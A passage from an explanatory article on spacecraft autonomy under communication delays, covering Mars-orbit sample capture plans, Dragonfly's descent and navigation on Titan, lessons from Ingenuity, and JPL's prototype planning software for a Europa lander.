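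These dockings were easier than the planned capture at Mars because controllers could watch almost live and intervene within seconds. The ascent craft also held itself steady and carried equipment that responded to the orbiter's radar, whereas the container in the NASA and ESA design would transmit no signals and could tumble up to 30 times a minute.

Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx faced communication delays like those at Mars. On Hayabusa2's first landing, in February 2019, controllers guided most of the descent by comparing its pictures with a model of the asteroid Ryugu. The spacecraft then steered itself the rest of the way using a small reflective ball it had dropped there months earlier, and touched down about a meter from its target. During an earlier rehearsal, in September 2018, its laser altimeter failed to get readings from the dark surface at about 600 meters, so the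 spacecraft followed its retreat rules, breaking off the descent and climbing away by itself.

OSIRIS-REx used terrain-relative navigation to collect its sample in October 2020, matching its pictures with a catalog of Bennu's surface features. The spacecraft was to back away 5 meters above the surface if its software predicted a touchdown in an area that people had marked as dangerous on its hazard map. It didn't need to, and touched down within a meter of its target. NASA had planned to guide the descent with a laser rangefinder, but Bennu turned out to be so rocky that the team needed a more precise method. As with Perseverance's landing, NASA chose this system more because the site was rough than because of the communication delay.

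The two asteroid missions are good evidence that a spacecraft can approach a target at centimeters per second, and abandon the approach, without help from Earth. They are weaker evidence that it can find the target, because their teams spent months mapping the surface first, and nobody can map a 20-centimeter container before the chase. But the orbiter's software only has to find the container's center, which is simpler than recognizing boulders.

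NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately hit the small asteroid Dimorphos in September 2022. Its camera could not distinguish Dimorphos from a larger companion until about the last hour before impact, when the software identified Dimorphos and steered toward it. But DART struck at about 6.1 kilometers per second, more than 100,000 times the orbiter's planned speed at capture, and it never had to brake, align an opening with its target or retreat.

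The orbiter's lidar has a longer flight record. Kanani and colleagues report that 48 units of an earlier model worked flawlessly on flights to the International Space Station. The newer model had flown there more than ten times and had also helped two spacecraft dock with satellites that gave no assistance. Airbus planned to test the last 25 meters of the Mars approach with a real lidar at a robotic facility in Germany.

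### Who might try it first

The American plan stalled over cost, with one estimate reaching $11 billion for samples that would not arrive before 2040. *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (Smith, 2026) reports that Congress provided $110 million for future Mars missions but did not set it aside for sample return. In January 2027, NASA will start a new study of ways to retrieve the samples. *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed* (David, 2026) reports that the study's final report is due in the winter of 2027–2028. The United States therefore has no settled design for the capture.

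ESA had awarded Airbus a €491 million contract for the orbiter in October 2020, and the main spacecraft had passed its critical design review, according to ESA's *Europe's Earth Return Orbiter reaches design maturity*. When American support weakened, ESA looked for another use for the orbiter. European Spaceflight's *ESA to Repurpose European Service Module and Earth Return Orbiter* describes a November 2025 proposal to turn it into a science and relay mission called ZefERO. In January 2026, officials spoke of a mission to study the Martian atmosphere, according to Aerospace America.

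By March, member states had called for the orbiter's cancellation, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Member States Call for Cancellation of Earth Return Orbiter*. ESA began talks with Airbus about reusing some of its technology, such as the electric engines. Cancelling the orbiter would also remove a future relay, since it was to pass over Perseverance's site six times a day. European ministers will meet in Rome on December 15, 2026, to set a direction for ESA's exploration program.

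That leaves China's Tianwen-3 as the mission most likely to attempt a capture first. It will launch around 2028 on two Long March 5 rockets and return its samples around 2031, according to Henan Provincial Government's *China's Tianwen 3 mission aims to lead in Mars sample return* (2026). Its goal is at least 500 grams of material (Hou, Liu and colleagues, *In search of signs of life on Mars*, 2025). In March 2026, engineers were building prototypes, and China Daily listed rendezvous in Mars orbit and sample capture and transfer among the technologies they still had to master.

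China's Tianwen-3 mission has a similar outline to Chang'e 5. Scientific American's *How China Could Win the Race to Return Rocks from Mars* describes a solid-fuel rocket that will launch a sample canister to dock with a waiting spacecraft, which will return it to Earth. cislunarspace.cn's *Tianwen-3 Mars Sample Return* (2026) gives the orbiter's altitude as about 350 kilometers, within the range that NASA and ESA had planned for their container.

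The difficulty of the capture will depend heavily on what the Chinese rocket delivers to Mars orbit. A canister attached to a craft with a radio beacon and its own steering, like the one Chang'e 5 used at the Moon, would be much easier to find and grip than a tumbling ball. In either case, a signal's round trip will take at least 140 times as long as it did for Chang'e 5, so controllers, who could stop a lunar docking within seconds, will have to decide in advance when the spacecraft should stop the capture on its own.

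## Dragonfly: flying and choosing landing sites on Titan

Dragonfly is a car-sized NASA rotorcraft that will explore Titan, Saturn's largest moon, by flying from one landing site to the next. It can wait on the ground for weeks. An orbiter approaching a sample container can pause at a hold point until people approve its next move, but Dragonfly can't wait long in the air because flying drains its battery.

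The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) is building Dragonfly, which should reach Titan in late 2034. Titan suits aircraft because its air is dense, with a surface pressure about 1.5 times Earth's, and its gravity is weak. Eight rotors, in pairs on four arms, will lift Dragonfly. A battery will power them, and a small nuclear generator will slowly recharge it between flights. Wright, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *EDL Concept of Operations for the Dragonfly Rotorcraft Mission to Titan*, expect about one flight every one or two Titan days. A Titan day lasts about 16 Earth days, so a three-year mission would include roughly 34 to 68 flights.

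Saturn has no relay orbiters, so Dragonfly will depend on its direct link to Earth. A signal takes 67 to 92 minutes each way. Even at the shortest distance, news of a takeoff would reach Earth 37 minutes after a half-hour flight had ended, and a reply would take another 67 minutes to reach Titan, so controllers could not steer the vehicle or call it back during the flight.

While Dragonfly is on the ground, its operators on Earth have plenty of time to respond. The Sun and Earth are always close together in Titan's sky, so Dragonfly loses contact at nightfall and regains it around sunrise. Servo Magazine's *Dragonfly* says the vehicle uses little power at night, when it recharges its battery and takes occasional seismic and weather readings. Daytime allows about eight Earth days of possible contact in each Titan day. Even if operators took a full Earth day to respond each time, they would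 have about eight chances to react before the next night.

### The descent

An unsteered capsule will carry Dragonfly through most of Titan's atmosphere under parachutes, much as Huygens descended in 2005. The rotorcraft will then drop out of the capsule and fly to a landing site it must find itself. The descent from the top of the atmosphere to the drop averages 129 minutes in simulations and can take almost two and a half hours.

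The vehicle wakes 190 minutes before entry and disables its safe mode for the descent. The arrival involves about 350 events, which flight software groups into about 30 activities. Each activity is a short script of commands, and rules based on timers or sensor readings determine when it may start.

| Time after entry | Height | Event | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 145 km | First parachute opens | Deceleration |
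| 113 minutes | 3.7 km | Main parachute opens | Air pressure |
| 115 minutes | 3.3 km | Heat shield falls away | Timer |
| 117 minutes | 2.9 km | Rotorcraft slides down 1 meter to expose its rotors | Preset sequence |
| 118 minutes | 2.8 km | Rotors stop the capsule's spin | Measured rotation |
| 129 minutes | 0.9 km | Rotorcraft drops free | Height above the ground |

A timer alone could not control this sequence, because the length of the descent is uncertain by nearly 1,000 seconds. Under the main parachute, the capsule sinks at about 3 meters per second. If a timer triggered the rotorcraft's release 500 seconds late, the rotorcraft would already have hit the ground.

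Before opening the first parachute, the software waits until the deceleration has passed 5 g, five times the acceleration of gravity on Earth, and then fallen to the level expected at one and a half times the speed of sound. Because the capsule wobbles at that speed, the software then waits until the capsule points almost straight into the airflow. If this does not happen within five seconds, the software opens the parachute anyway.

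For most of the descent, Dragonfly can send only tones, each standing for an event or a fault. It holds each tone for about a minute so that antennas on Earth can detect it. Even when Saturn is closest to Earth, a reply sent as soon as news of entry arrived would typically reach Dragonfly after the rotorcraft had left the capsule, so the tones can only help people reconstruct a failure afterward.

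### The first landing

Dragonfly drops from the capsule when it measures a height of 906 meters above the ground. It falls freely for a few seconds to get clear, then has to start controlled flight. A vehicle that sinks straight into the air pushed down by its rotors can lose lift in the turbulence. Dragonfly therefore rolls to one side and moves out of the disturbed air, which should take 18 to 24 seconds. During this maneuver it relies only on its inertial sensors, which are gyroscopes that measure rotation and accelerometers that measure changes in speed.

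The vehicle then turns north and descends to about 110 meters, where it levels off and begins scanning the ground with a lidar. The dunes in the landing area run roughly east to west, so a northward path crosses both the dunes and the flatter ground between them. From that height, the lidar's 15-degree view covers a strip about 29 meters wide.

Software turns the scan into a relief map and searches it for circles at least 10 meters in radius with few or no hazards. The hazards are mainly rocks taller than 25 centimeters and slopes steeper than 10 degrees. The software ranks the candidates by estimated chance of a safe touchdown. A site must also appear in the navigation camera's pictures, because Dragonfly will have flown past it and will need those pictures to find it again.

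Dragonfly then turns around, matches new pictures with the saved ones and descends steeply over the site. It slows to 1 meter per second on the way down to 20 meters, and to 0.4 meters per second after that. Below 20 meters it does not use the camera and lidar, since dust from the rotors could obscure their view. For the last 5 meters it uses only the inertial sensors, and the software is committed to landing. The whole flight should take 20 to 40 minutes, and the vehicle must touch down with more than half its battery charge.

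Dragonfly will have more autonomy in choosing its first landing site on Titan than in choosing any later one. It will have no hazard map like Perseverance's, because the Cassini spacecraft's radar images of Titan are too coarse to make one. People have chosen the region, near Selk crater, and set the limits for rocks and slopes, but the vehicle will select the landing site before anyone has seen it.

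### Navigating without a map

On later flights, Dragonfly will cover several kilometers, typically cruising about 400 meters up at around 10 meters per second. Titan has no navigation satellites and no useful magnetic field, and Dragonfly can't navigate by the stars near the surface. *Preliminary Design of the Dragonfly Navigation Filter* (Schilling, McGee and colleagues, 2023) describes how the vehicle can estimate its position from four kinds of sensor.

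| Sensor | Readings per second | Used to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two inertial units | 200 | Rotation and acceleration |
| Two pressure sensors | 10 | Altitude |
| Lidar | 5 to 10 | Height above the ground and its slope |
| Navigation camera | 1 | Sideways movement |

Before takeoff, the vehicle finds north by sitting still and sensing Titan's rotation with its gyroscopes. Titan turns only about 0.94 degrees an hour, so reaching a given accuracy takes about 16 times longer than on Earth. In 500 simulated cases, an hour of sensing reduced the heading error to less than 1 degree, with a margin of three standard deviations. A 1-degree error would still put the vehicle 87 meters to one side of its course after 5 kilometers.

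In flight, the accelerometers provide a continuous estimate of speed and position, but small errors build up quickly. A constant acceleration error a produces a position error of

e = ½at²

after time t. If the vehicle misjudges its tilt by 0.2 degrees, it mistakes a small part of Titan's gravity for sideways acceleration. The resulting position error is more than 8 meters after one minute and more than 200 meters after five.

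The camera limits this drift through visual odometry, the method Perseverance uses to track its wheels' progress. Software shifts one picture over another until the patterns of the ground line up. For a camera pointing straight down over flat ground, the distance traveled between pictures is

s = hp/f

Here h is the height above the ground, p is the shift in pixels, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a picture 512 pixels wide with a 90-degree view, f is 256, so a shift of 64 pixels at a height of 400 meters means the vehicle has moved 100 meters.

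If the errors in successive matches are independent and have a typical size σ, the total error after n matches is about σ√n. Comparing pictures taken farther apart reduces the number of matches, but uneven ground then looks more different between pictures, which makes each match less accurate. Schilling and colleagues found that keeping two earlier pictures for comparison, instead of one, greatly reduced the accumulated error.

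A navigation filter combines the readings. Dragonfly's is an extended Kalman filter, a standard method that weighs a prediction against a measurement according to how uncertain each one is. In one dimension, it works like this:

x₂ = x₁ + K(z − x₁), where K = P/(P + R)

x₁ is the predicted position, z is the measured position and x₂ is the new estimate. P and R are the squares of the uncertainties in the prediction and the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts that the vehicle is 3,000 meters from takeoff, give or take 20, and a picture match gives 3,030 meters, give or take 5. K is then 400/425, or 0.94. The new estimate is about 3,028 meters, with an uncertainty of just under 5.

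Dragonfly's preliminary design applies this method to 47 quantities ten times a second. These quantities include sensor errors, so a good picture match can also improve later accelerometer readings. The camera software needs about 0.9 seconds to process a picture, during which the vehicle may travel 9 meters. The filter therefore stores its estimate of where the vehicle was when the camera took the picture.

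### Breadcrumbs

Visual odometry measures movement, so it cannot by itself remove an error that has already built up. To return to a place, Dragonfly saves pictures, called breadcrumbs, along its route. With each picture it stores its own estimated position, orientation and height, and the uncertainty in those estimates. On the way back, the software chooses the saved picture that should overlap most with the current view and measures the offset between them. It keeps some breadcrumbs for the next flight.

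Breadcrumbs can make the filter overconfident because their stored positions share errors. If the vehicle has drifted 20 meters east of its estimated position and saves ten breadcrumbs before the drift changes much, all ten positions are wrong by nearly the same amount. A filter that treated them as ten independent measurements could cut its uncertainty from 20 meters to about 6 while remaining 20 meters off. It would then give too little weight to later readings that could correct the error.

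The full solution is simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM, in which the filter estimates the positions of the vehicle and every landmark together. The filter needs a table of how the error in each quantity relates to the error in every other. For 47 quantities, the table has 2,209 entries (47 × 47). Adding a hundred breadcrumbs with three coordinates each would raise the total to 347 quantities and the table to 120,409 entries, about 55 times as many. The filter would have to update that table throughout the flight, on a processor that runs at about 198 megahertz and also controls the vehicle.

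Schilling and colleagues concluded that the processor could not handle this. Their filter tracks only two breadcrumbs, the latest it has used from the current flight and the latest it has used from an earlier flight. The rest stay in a database. When the filter switches to a new breadcrumb, it estimates how that breadcrumb's error relates to the vehicle's own, which keeps the filter's uncertainty estimate from shrinking too fast. The method is an approximation, but it worked well in simulations that used terrain from the Namib Desert.

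In those simulations, Dragonfly's position relative to the saved pictures was accurate to within 5 meters once it had matched one or more breadcrumbs from the previous flight. Altitude was less certain, because scientists do not know exactly how Titan's air pressure changes with height. Even after one or two Titan days of measurements, the error could be about 10 meters at a cruising height of 400 meters.

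Dragonfly can tolerate much larger errors in its position on a map of Titan because it only has to return to ground that it has photographed. An error that affects both its estimated position and the site's stored position largely cancels out.

### Scouting a site before landing there

Dragonfly's designers plan its flights to give people on Earth time to choose landing sites. On a scouting flight, the vehicle surveys a new area and returns to where it took off. It later sends its pictures and lidar maps to Earth, where people select a landing site. On the next flight, called a leapfrog, Dragonfly passes over that site, surveys another area farther on, and comes back to land at the selected site.

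| Flight | Route | New area surveyed | Landing site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | A to B to A | B | A |
| First leapfrog | A to B to C to B | C | B |
| Second leapfrog | B to C to D to C | D | C |

This leapfrog method uses extra energy. If the landing areas are 3 kilometers apart, Dragonfly flies 9 kilometers for every 3 kilometers it moves forward. In return, it does not have to assess unfamiliar ground during a routine flight. The team can study rocks and slopes for days, and scientists can consider whether the site is worth visiting, which a hazard detector cannot assess.

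| Decision | Who makes it | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| First landing site | Vehicle, within limits people set | Minutes |
| Next area to survey | People | Days or weeks |
| Later landing sites | People, from scouting data | Days or weeks |
| Steering and position estimates | Vehicle | Seconds or less |
| Cutting a flight short | Vehicle, following rules people wrote | Seconds to minutes |
| Whether and where to drill | People | Days or weeks |

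The science cameras help the team on Earth make decisions. GeekRadar's *Dragonfly’s cameras turn a Maryland cleanroom into a preview* (2026) explains that two point down so the team can inspect the ground under the vehicle before using the drill or seismometer. Another can resolve details in grains about a millimeter across.

Dragonfly flies itself, but its freedom in flight is limited because people still choose where it lands. These flights are faster and riskier than the drives that Perseverance's AutoNav controls.

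### Continue, return or land at once

A fault in flight may leave no time to reach the planned site. According to Aerospace America, NASA and APL have prepared decision trees for several common scenarios to help the flight computer determine when Dragonfly should land immediately. Each tree is a set of questions that lead to a preset response. The main alternatives are to continue the flight or return to a known site.

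The choice depends heavily on energy. A vehicle can safely choose a route only if

E ≥ F + L + M

where E is the energy left in the battery, F is the energy needed to reach the landing site, L is the energy needed to land, and M is a reserve.

In a hypothetical leapfrog flight, Dragonfly has passed site B, where it is due to land later. It is three minutes beyond B and two minutes from area C, and a headwind or a damaged rotor has raised its power use by 25 percent. The table gives energy in minutes of normal flight and assumes that surveying C takes two minutes, landing takes four and the reserve is six.

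| Choice | Flying | Landing | Reserve | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to C, survey it and return to B | 11.25 | 5 | 6 | 22.25 |
| Return to B now | 3.75 | 5 | 6 | 14.75 |

The vehicle could continue with 25 minutes of energy left, but should return to B with 20. If a battery fault left only 8 minutes, it could not reach B and land even by using the whole reserve, so it should start looking for safe ground where it is.

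Navigation faults complicate the rule. If the main inertial unit fails, a backup can take over, and the filter keeps estimating the backup's errors during the flight so that the backup is ready. But if the camera stops producing good matches, the vehicle may be unable to find the site even with enough energy to return. Landing immediately could then be safer, if the lidar still works and the ground below is reasonably flat.

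Landing serves the same purpose for Dragonfly as safe mode does for a spacecraft in cruise. Once upright on firm ground, Dragonfly can keep warm and wait for people to investigate. The rules therefore only have to get it down safely, and people on Earth can decide whether to fly again. A needless landing might delay exploration by a few weeks, but continuing with a serious fault could end the mission.

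### What Ingenuity proved

NASA's 1.8-kilogram Ingenuity helicopter, which traveled to Mars with Perseverance, is the only aircraft with rotors to have flown on another world. JPL planned up to five test flights within 30 sols, but Ingenuity made 72 between April 19, 2021, and January 18, 2024, covering about 17 kilometers in just over two hours of flying.

Ingenuity's division of work was similar to Dragonfly's. People on Earth sent a flight plan, and the helicopter followed it using inertial sensors, a laser altimeter and a downward camera. Its flights showed that a rotorcraft could take off, navigate by visual odometry and land on another planet without live control. They also let JPL gradually give the helicopter more autonomy. For example, a software update in 2022 let it avoid hazards when landing.

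Ingenuity's sixth flight, in May 2021, exposed a weakness in visual navigation. The software lost one picture and attached the wrong time to each picture that followed. As a result, the helicopter kept correcting errors that did not exist and rocked back and forth until it came in to land. It landed safely, within about 5 meters of its target, partly because its software stopped using the camera during the final descent. Dragonfly will also stop using its camera near the ground, though mainly because of dust.

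Ingenuity measured its motion by tracking distinct features on the ground, and its flights ended in January 2024 after it reached an area of smooth sand ripples with too few of them. A flight on January 6 ended early in an emergency landing. On January 18, JPL sent the helicopter straight up to 12 meters to help establish where it was. JPL's investigation concluded that navigation errors probably gave it too much sideways speed as it landed. It hit a sloping ripple and tipped rapidly, and the strain broke its rotor blades.

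Dragonfly will explore a dune field, so this failure is directly relevant. Unlike Ingenuity's software, Dragonfly's compares the pattern across a whole picture. *Preliminary Flight Testing of Dragonfly's Electro-Optical Terrain Sensing Function* (Witte, Jenkins and colleagues, 2022) explains that designers chose this approach because they did not know how many clear features Titan's surface would have. The software also rejects a match if the second-best alignment scores more than 60 percent as high as the best. This should catch many false matches on repetitive ripples, but after a rejection the vehicle has to rely on its inertial sensors until it gets a good match.

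Dragonfly should cope with a short gap in camera navigation. The descent from 20 meters, made without the camera, takes about 50 seconds at 0.4 meters per second. Over that time, a tilt error of 0.2 degrees would add about 0.24 meters per second of sideways speed and move the vehicle about 6 meters. That would still be inside a site with a 10-meter radius, but with limited room for other errors. A long stretch of failed image matches before the final descent would be more dangerous, because the vehicle could begin landing with the wrong speed.

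### Tests before launch

APL has tested the navigation method on two half-scale drones, which had made more than 100 flights in the year before Johns Hopkins APL (2022) described the program. In May 2022, Witte and colleagues took the design to the Imperial Sand Dunes in California. Four flights on May 12 were fully autonomous, from takeoff to landing:

| Flight | Horizontal distance | Duration | Landing error |
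|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 1,223 meters | 7.7 minutes | 2.1 meters |
| Leapfrog | 1,428 meters | 7.3 minutes | 2.2 meters |
| Leapfrog | 1,705 meters | 8.5 minutes | 11.8 meters |
| Scout | 2,454 meters | 11.2 minutes | 6.0 meters |

One of the four landings would have missed a site with a 10-meter radius. The drone had some disadvantages that Dragonfly should not share. Its camera was miscalibrated, and the team later estimated that it pointed about 1.4 degrees away from where the software assumed. Its simple laser rangefinder also could not measure the slope of the dunes. However, Dragonfly will have to fly about three times as long and at four times the height.

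The tests also revealed problems that simulations had missed or underestimated. Near midday, the drone's shadow stayed in the same place in each picture while the ground moved, which interfered with the image-matching software. Titan's dim, diffuse light should prevent this. On a dusk flight over sand with little visible detail, faint fixed patterns from the camera's sensor caused the software to reject several matches. It accepted them after the team subtracted the patterns and reprocessed the pictures.

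Dragonfly passed its critical design review, the main check before construction, about a year before Wright and colleagues presented their paper in January 2026. Assembly and testing of the flight vehicle began in early 2026. According to NASA, engineers had carried out the first trials of the full-scale parachutes in Arizona by April and planned another series for October.

On October 23, NASA (2026) announced that Dragonfly had completed its first simulated flight. The simulation began with the vehicle scanning Titan's dunes after separating from its capsule. Such a test can show whether the software responds correctly and in time, but only to the terrain and faults engineers included. By mid-November, the team had installed and tested all seven science cameras, having fitted two navigation cameras earlier in the year. NASA plans to launch the mission on a Falcon Heavy rocket in July 2028.

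Signal delay forces Dragonfly to control its own flights, but using a flying craft was a design choice. Wright and colleagues argue that a stationary lander could not sample Titan's variety because the most interesting environments are far apart. Eos' *A Dragonfly for Titan* notes that in 2000, autonomous drones could not yet fly without something like GPS. NASA could choose such an ambitious mission only once engineers had reason to trust the navigation.

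That trust still depends on tests on Earth. Perseverance's team could try its onboard planner briefly on Mars before relying on it, but Dragonfly's first flight on Titan will begin in midair and must end with a landing at an unknown site. If that flight succeeds, operators can extend Dragonfly's range more gradually, starting with short scouting flights that return to the same spot.

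## Lander concepts for Europa and Enceladus

JPL has developed a concept for a lander that would dig about 10 centimeters into the ice of Europa, a moon of Jupiter, analyze samples for biosignatures (possible signs of life) and send the results to Earth. Its battery could not be recharged, so waiting for instructions would use up energy needed for science. Dragonfly can wait on Titan for weeks because its nuclear generator recharges its battery. NASA has not committed to flying the Europa lander, but JPL has built and tested prototype software that would let it choose many of its own samples.

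### Half of every orbit out of contact

Europa circles Jupiter every 85.2 hours and always keeps the same side toward the planet. From most places on its surface, Earth is therefore above the horizon for about 42 hours and below it for the next 42. The Europa lander concept relies on a direct-to-Earth link, which works only while Earth is in view.

Jupiter's radiation damages electronics and breaks down complex chemicals in the top layer of ice, so the lander has to dig. Nobody knows how hard the digging will be. Wagner, Mauceri and colleagues, in *Demonstrating Autonomy for Complex Space Missions*, expect that even Europa Clipper, a NASA spacecraft due to reach Jupiter in 2030, will not show the surface in enough detail to plan the work.

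Wagner and colleagues plan for a 30-day mission, though they also give a range of 20 to 30 days. *Onboard Scheduling and Execution to Address Uncertainty for a Planetary Lander* (Chien, de la Croix and colleagues, 2022) also assumes about 30 days. The table shows how many times people could react to a result in that time. The last column assumes a team that works around the clock and takes six hours to make each decision. With a signal delay of 45 minutes each way, each loop from result to response takes 7.5 hours, so five fit into each contact window.

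| Lifetime | Study | Complete orbits | Reactions, one per orbit | Reactions, five per orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | Wagner and colleagues, low end | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 30 days | Wagner and colleagues; Chien and colleagues | 8 | 8 | 40 |

Forty chances to react would be far more than Philae's team had. A lander that dug three trenches and took three samples from each would require 12 choices, three of digging sites and nine of sampling targets. With forty chances to react, people on Earth could in principle make them all.

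If the lander finished a step just after Earth set, it would have to wait about 42 hours for contact, or 6 percent of a 30-day mission, while its heaters and electronics drained the battery. The planned timeline also requires the lander to dig its first trench during Europa's first full orbit of Jupiter after landing, which leaves time for the team on Earth to review data and send new commands only once before the digging is done.

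### A tree of tasks

JPL began building the prototype in 2019. It simulates the lander, the surface of Europa and the radio link, and it can run different decision-making programs. The team tried TRACE, which follows a flowchart that engineers draw in advance, and MEXEC, an onboard planner that searches for a good schedule.

In *Utility-Driven Approach to Onboard Scheduling and Execution for an Autonomous Europa Lander*, Russino, Wang and colleagues describe how MEXEC represents the mission as a hierarchical task network, a tree in which large tasks branch into smaller ones. "Sample site 1" might branch into digging a trench, choosing a target, collecting ice, moving it to the instruments, analyzing it and sending the results. A second branch skips the digging if the trench already exists, and others send compressed data instead of the full data. Each small task includes its expected duration,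 energy use and effects, and the conditions it needs.

Engineers give each result a utility, a number for how much they value it. Most of that utility counts only when the data reach Earth, so the planner is less likely to schedule collecting a sample without reserving enough energy to send the results.

The planner starts with an empty plan and adds one branch of the tree at a time. It discards any plan that needs more energy than the battery holds. To decide which combination to try next, it uses the score

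h = U + u/c

where U is the utility of the plan so far, u is the utility of the new branch and c is its energy cost. When the search reaches its limit, the planner picks the plan with the highest total utility among those it has built.

The version in the full prototype uses a ranked list of scores instead of a single number. Compliance with mission rules comes first, then the results of sample analysis, then pictures from the earlier steps. The planner compares two plans on the first score and moves to the next only if they tie. A plan with one sample therefore beats a plan with none, however many tremors the second would record.

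Wagner and colleagues accept that this can produce less science. The lander would choose a sample with a tiny chance of containing a biosignature over a seismometer reading much more likely to be valuable. But operators can see which priority decided the choice, and they don't have to work out how many tremors are worth one sample.

### Choosing where to dig next

Unlike Perseverance's planner, the software can choose some of its own targets. The lander photographs the area within reach of its arm, and the software ranks the possible digging sites and starts with the best. Under a rule set by people, the lander takes up to three samples from a trench but moves on to the next site as soon as a sample shows no biosignature.

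To apply that rule, the lander must evaluate its own results. The prototype combines nine lines of evidence, including the pattern of chemicals in the sample and any structures that look like cells. Software scores each line from 0 to 1, then compares the score with a threshold that people can change to count the evidence as present or absent. It then looks for combinations that scientists have agreed to treat as positive. A mistake could send the lander away from the best trench on Europa, but it would not destroy any data.

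In the reference mission, the lander stops at each step of its first three digging and sampling activities until the ground team releases a hold. If team members are satisfied with the lander's judgment, they can remove the holds and let it sample freely. They can also change the ranking of sites or send a new plan. Perseverance's team ran similar short trials before adopting the rover's planner, but the Europa team would have days instead of months to build trust.

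### When the ice is harder than expected

The software has two main ways to respond when something doesn't go as planned. Flexible execution makes small corrections without a new search, much as Perseverance's plan controller does. It can also retry a failed task immediately if its conditions still hold.

To replan, the prototype searches the tree again using the battery charge, time and results the lander now has. After the first sample, it also replaces its estimates of the energy and time needed to sample at that site with the measured values. If sampling took twice as much energy as estimated, the next plan might include fewer samples.

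As on Philae, the battery estimate is uncertain, because the software has to calculate the remaining charge from the energy each activity has used.

### Another sample, or the data already on board?

Near the end of the mission, the lander has to stop collecting and send what it has. Wagner and colleagues call this transition "communicate until death." It should happen when the remaining energy equals the energy needed to send all the data that must reach Earth. Before that point, the lander can take another sample only if

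B ≥ D + S + C

where B is the remaining charge, D is the energy needed to send the stored data, S is the energy needed to collect and analyze the new sample, and C is the energy needed to send the new results.

The table gives a hypothetical case, with all figures as percentages of a full battery. Sending the stored data would take 30 percent.

| Option | New work, S | Sending new results, C | Sending stored data, D | Total |
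|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the open trench, full data | 18 | 8 | 30 | 56 |
| Sample from the open trench, compressed data | 18 | 3 | 30 | 51 |
| Sample from a new trench, compressed data | 33 | 3 | 30 | 66 |
| Seismometer reading | 2 | 1 | 30 | 33 |
| No new work | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

With 60 percent of its energy left, the lander can take another sample from the open trench and send the full data. With 52 percent, it has to compress the new data. With 45 percent, it has only enough energy for the seismometer reading, and at 30 percent it has to start sending its data.

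The mission rules can change what the lander does next. If the last sample had no biosignature, the rules call for moving to a new trench, but the lander doesn't have enough energy for that even with 60 percent of its battery left. It would take the seismometer reading instead. A person might prefer to break the rule and try the open trench again, since the lander would otherwise collect no more samples.

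A real lander would also need an energy reserve. If poor radio conditions cut the data rate to a tenth, sending the stored data would take ten times as long and require far more energy than the battery held, so the lander would have to choose which results to send and lose the rest.

### Four methods compared

*Analyzing the Efficacy of Flexible Execution, Replanning, and Plan Optimization* (Wang, Russino and colleagues, 2022) compares four ways to run the mission. The simplest is a fixed plan that ends at the first failure. The second is a fixed plan that pauses after a failure until people on Earth solve the problem. The third adds flexible execution, and the fourth also adds replanning. Russino and colleagues later extended the work.

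Both studies assume that each task has a 10 percent chance of failing, so a chain of ten tasks would finish without a failure only about 35 percent of the time. Flexible execution can fix 30 percent of failures and replanning can fix another 42 percent, which leaves 28 percent for people on Earth to handle.

For the three methods that can recover, the energy left for useful work is

E = B − n(p₁c₁ + p₂c₂)

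B is the battery's energy and n is the number of tasks. A task needs help from Earth with probability p₁, and each wait for that help uses energy c₁. A task needs replanning with probability p₂, and replanning uses energy c₂. Predicted utility is E times the average utility per unit of energy, plus a bonus for replanning, because only replanning can take advantage of a discovery made during the mission.

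The table applies the studies' failure rates to a simple example with 100 units of energy and 20 tasks, in which each replanning uses 1 unit. For the fixed plan without recovery, it shows the energy used by the nine tasks the plan would complete on average before a failure. The table leaves out the bonus for discoveries.

| Method | p₁ | p₂ | Useful energy if a wait costs 5 | Useful energy if a wait costs 20 |
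|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | – | – | 45 | 45 |
| Fixed plan with ground recovery | 0.10 | 0 | 90 | 60 |
| Flexible execution | 0.07 | 0 | 93 | 72 |
| Flexible execution with replanning | 0.028 | 0.042 | 96 | 88 |

The most autonomous method gains only about 7 percent over ground recovery when waiting for Earth uses little energy, but almost 50 percent when it uses a lot. The case for autonomy therefore depends heavily on how much energy the lander uses while it waits, which varies with its heaters, when the failure occurs and how quickly the team on Earth responds.

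The researchers tested the four methods in three simulated scenarios and averaged the utility over 50 runs. In the base scenario, the energy each task used varied around its predicted value with a standard deviation of 10 percent. In another, tasks used an average of 10 percent more energy than predicted, and in the third, 10 percent less. In the base scenario, the methods ranked as expected, with replanning first and the fixed plan last.

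That order is weak evidence, because the assumptions nearly guarantee it. Flexible execution uses no extra resources in the model and replaces some waits that do, so it can't do worse than ground recovery. Replanning must also do better if it uses fewer resources than waiting for Earth. The simulations assume that failures are independent and that every repair works, but a jammed drill on Europa might make every later task harder, and operators on Earth might be unable to fix it.

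In one of the other two scenarios, tasks used 10 percent more energy. The result for ground recovery hardly changed, while replanning lost more because it had less energy to follow up discoveries. In the other, tasks used 10 percent less energy, and ground recovery improved considerably because the lander could complete one more round of sampling. Utility comes in large steps, so a little extra energy can allow a whole extra sample or make no difference. Similarly, a one-hour delay might have no effect, or it might make the lander miss its window for contacting Earth and wait another 42 hours to send its results.

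An earlier study, Wang, Russino and colleagues (2020), in *Using Flexible Execution, Replanning, and Model Parameter Updates to Address Environmental Uncertainty*, used a different set of methods and had no option for help from Earth. Its results, from 50 runs of each method, show which additions made the most difference:

| Method in the 2020 study | Median utility | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|
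| Fixed plan with safety margins | 1,585 | 1,325 |
| Flexible execution | 3,911 | 4,195 |
| Flexible execution with replanning | 4,185 | 4,027 |
| The same, with updated predictions | 4,372 | 4,327 |

Flexible execution roughly tripled the mean. The fixed plan needed such large energy margins that it had room for only one sample, while the flexible plan could attempt three. Adding replanning lowered the mean by about 4 percent, though it made very poor missions less likely. With both replanning and updated predictions, the mean was only 3 percent higher than with flexible execution alone. Flexible execution, the simplest form of autonomy and the easiest to test, therefore provided most of the benefit in this simulation.

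### Twelve simulated missions

Wagner and colleagues ran TRACE and MEXEC through 12 more detailed missions. In some, the battery lost charge suddenly or the surroundings were 15 °C colder than expected. In others, the instruments produced too much data, the radio slowed down or people changed the plan. Both programs met most of the success criteria.

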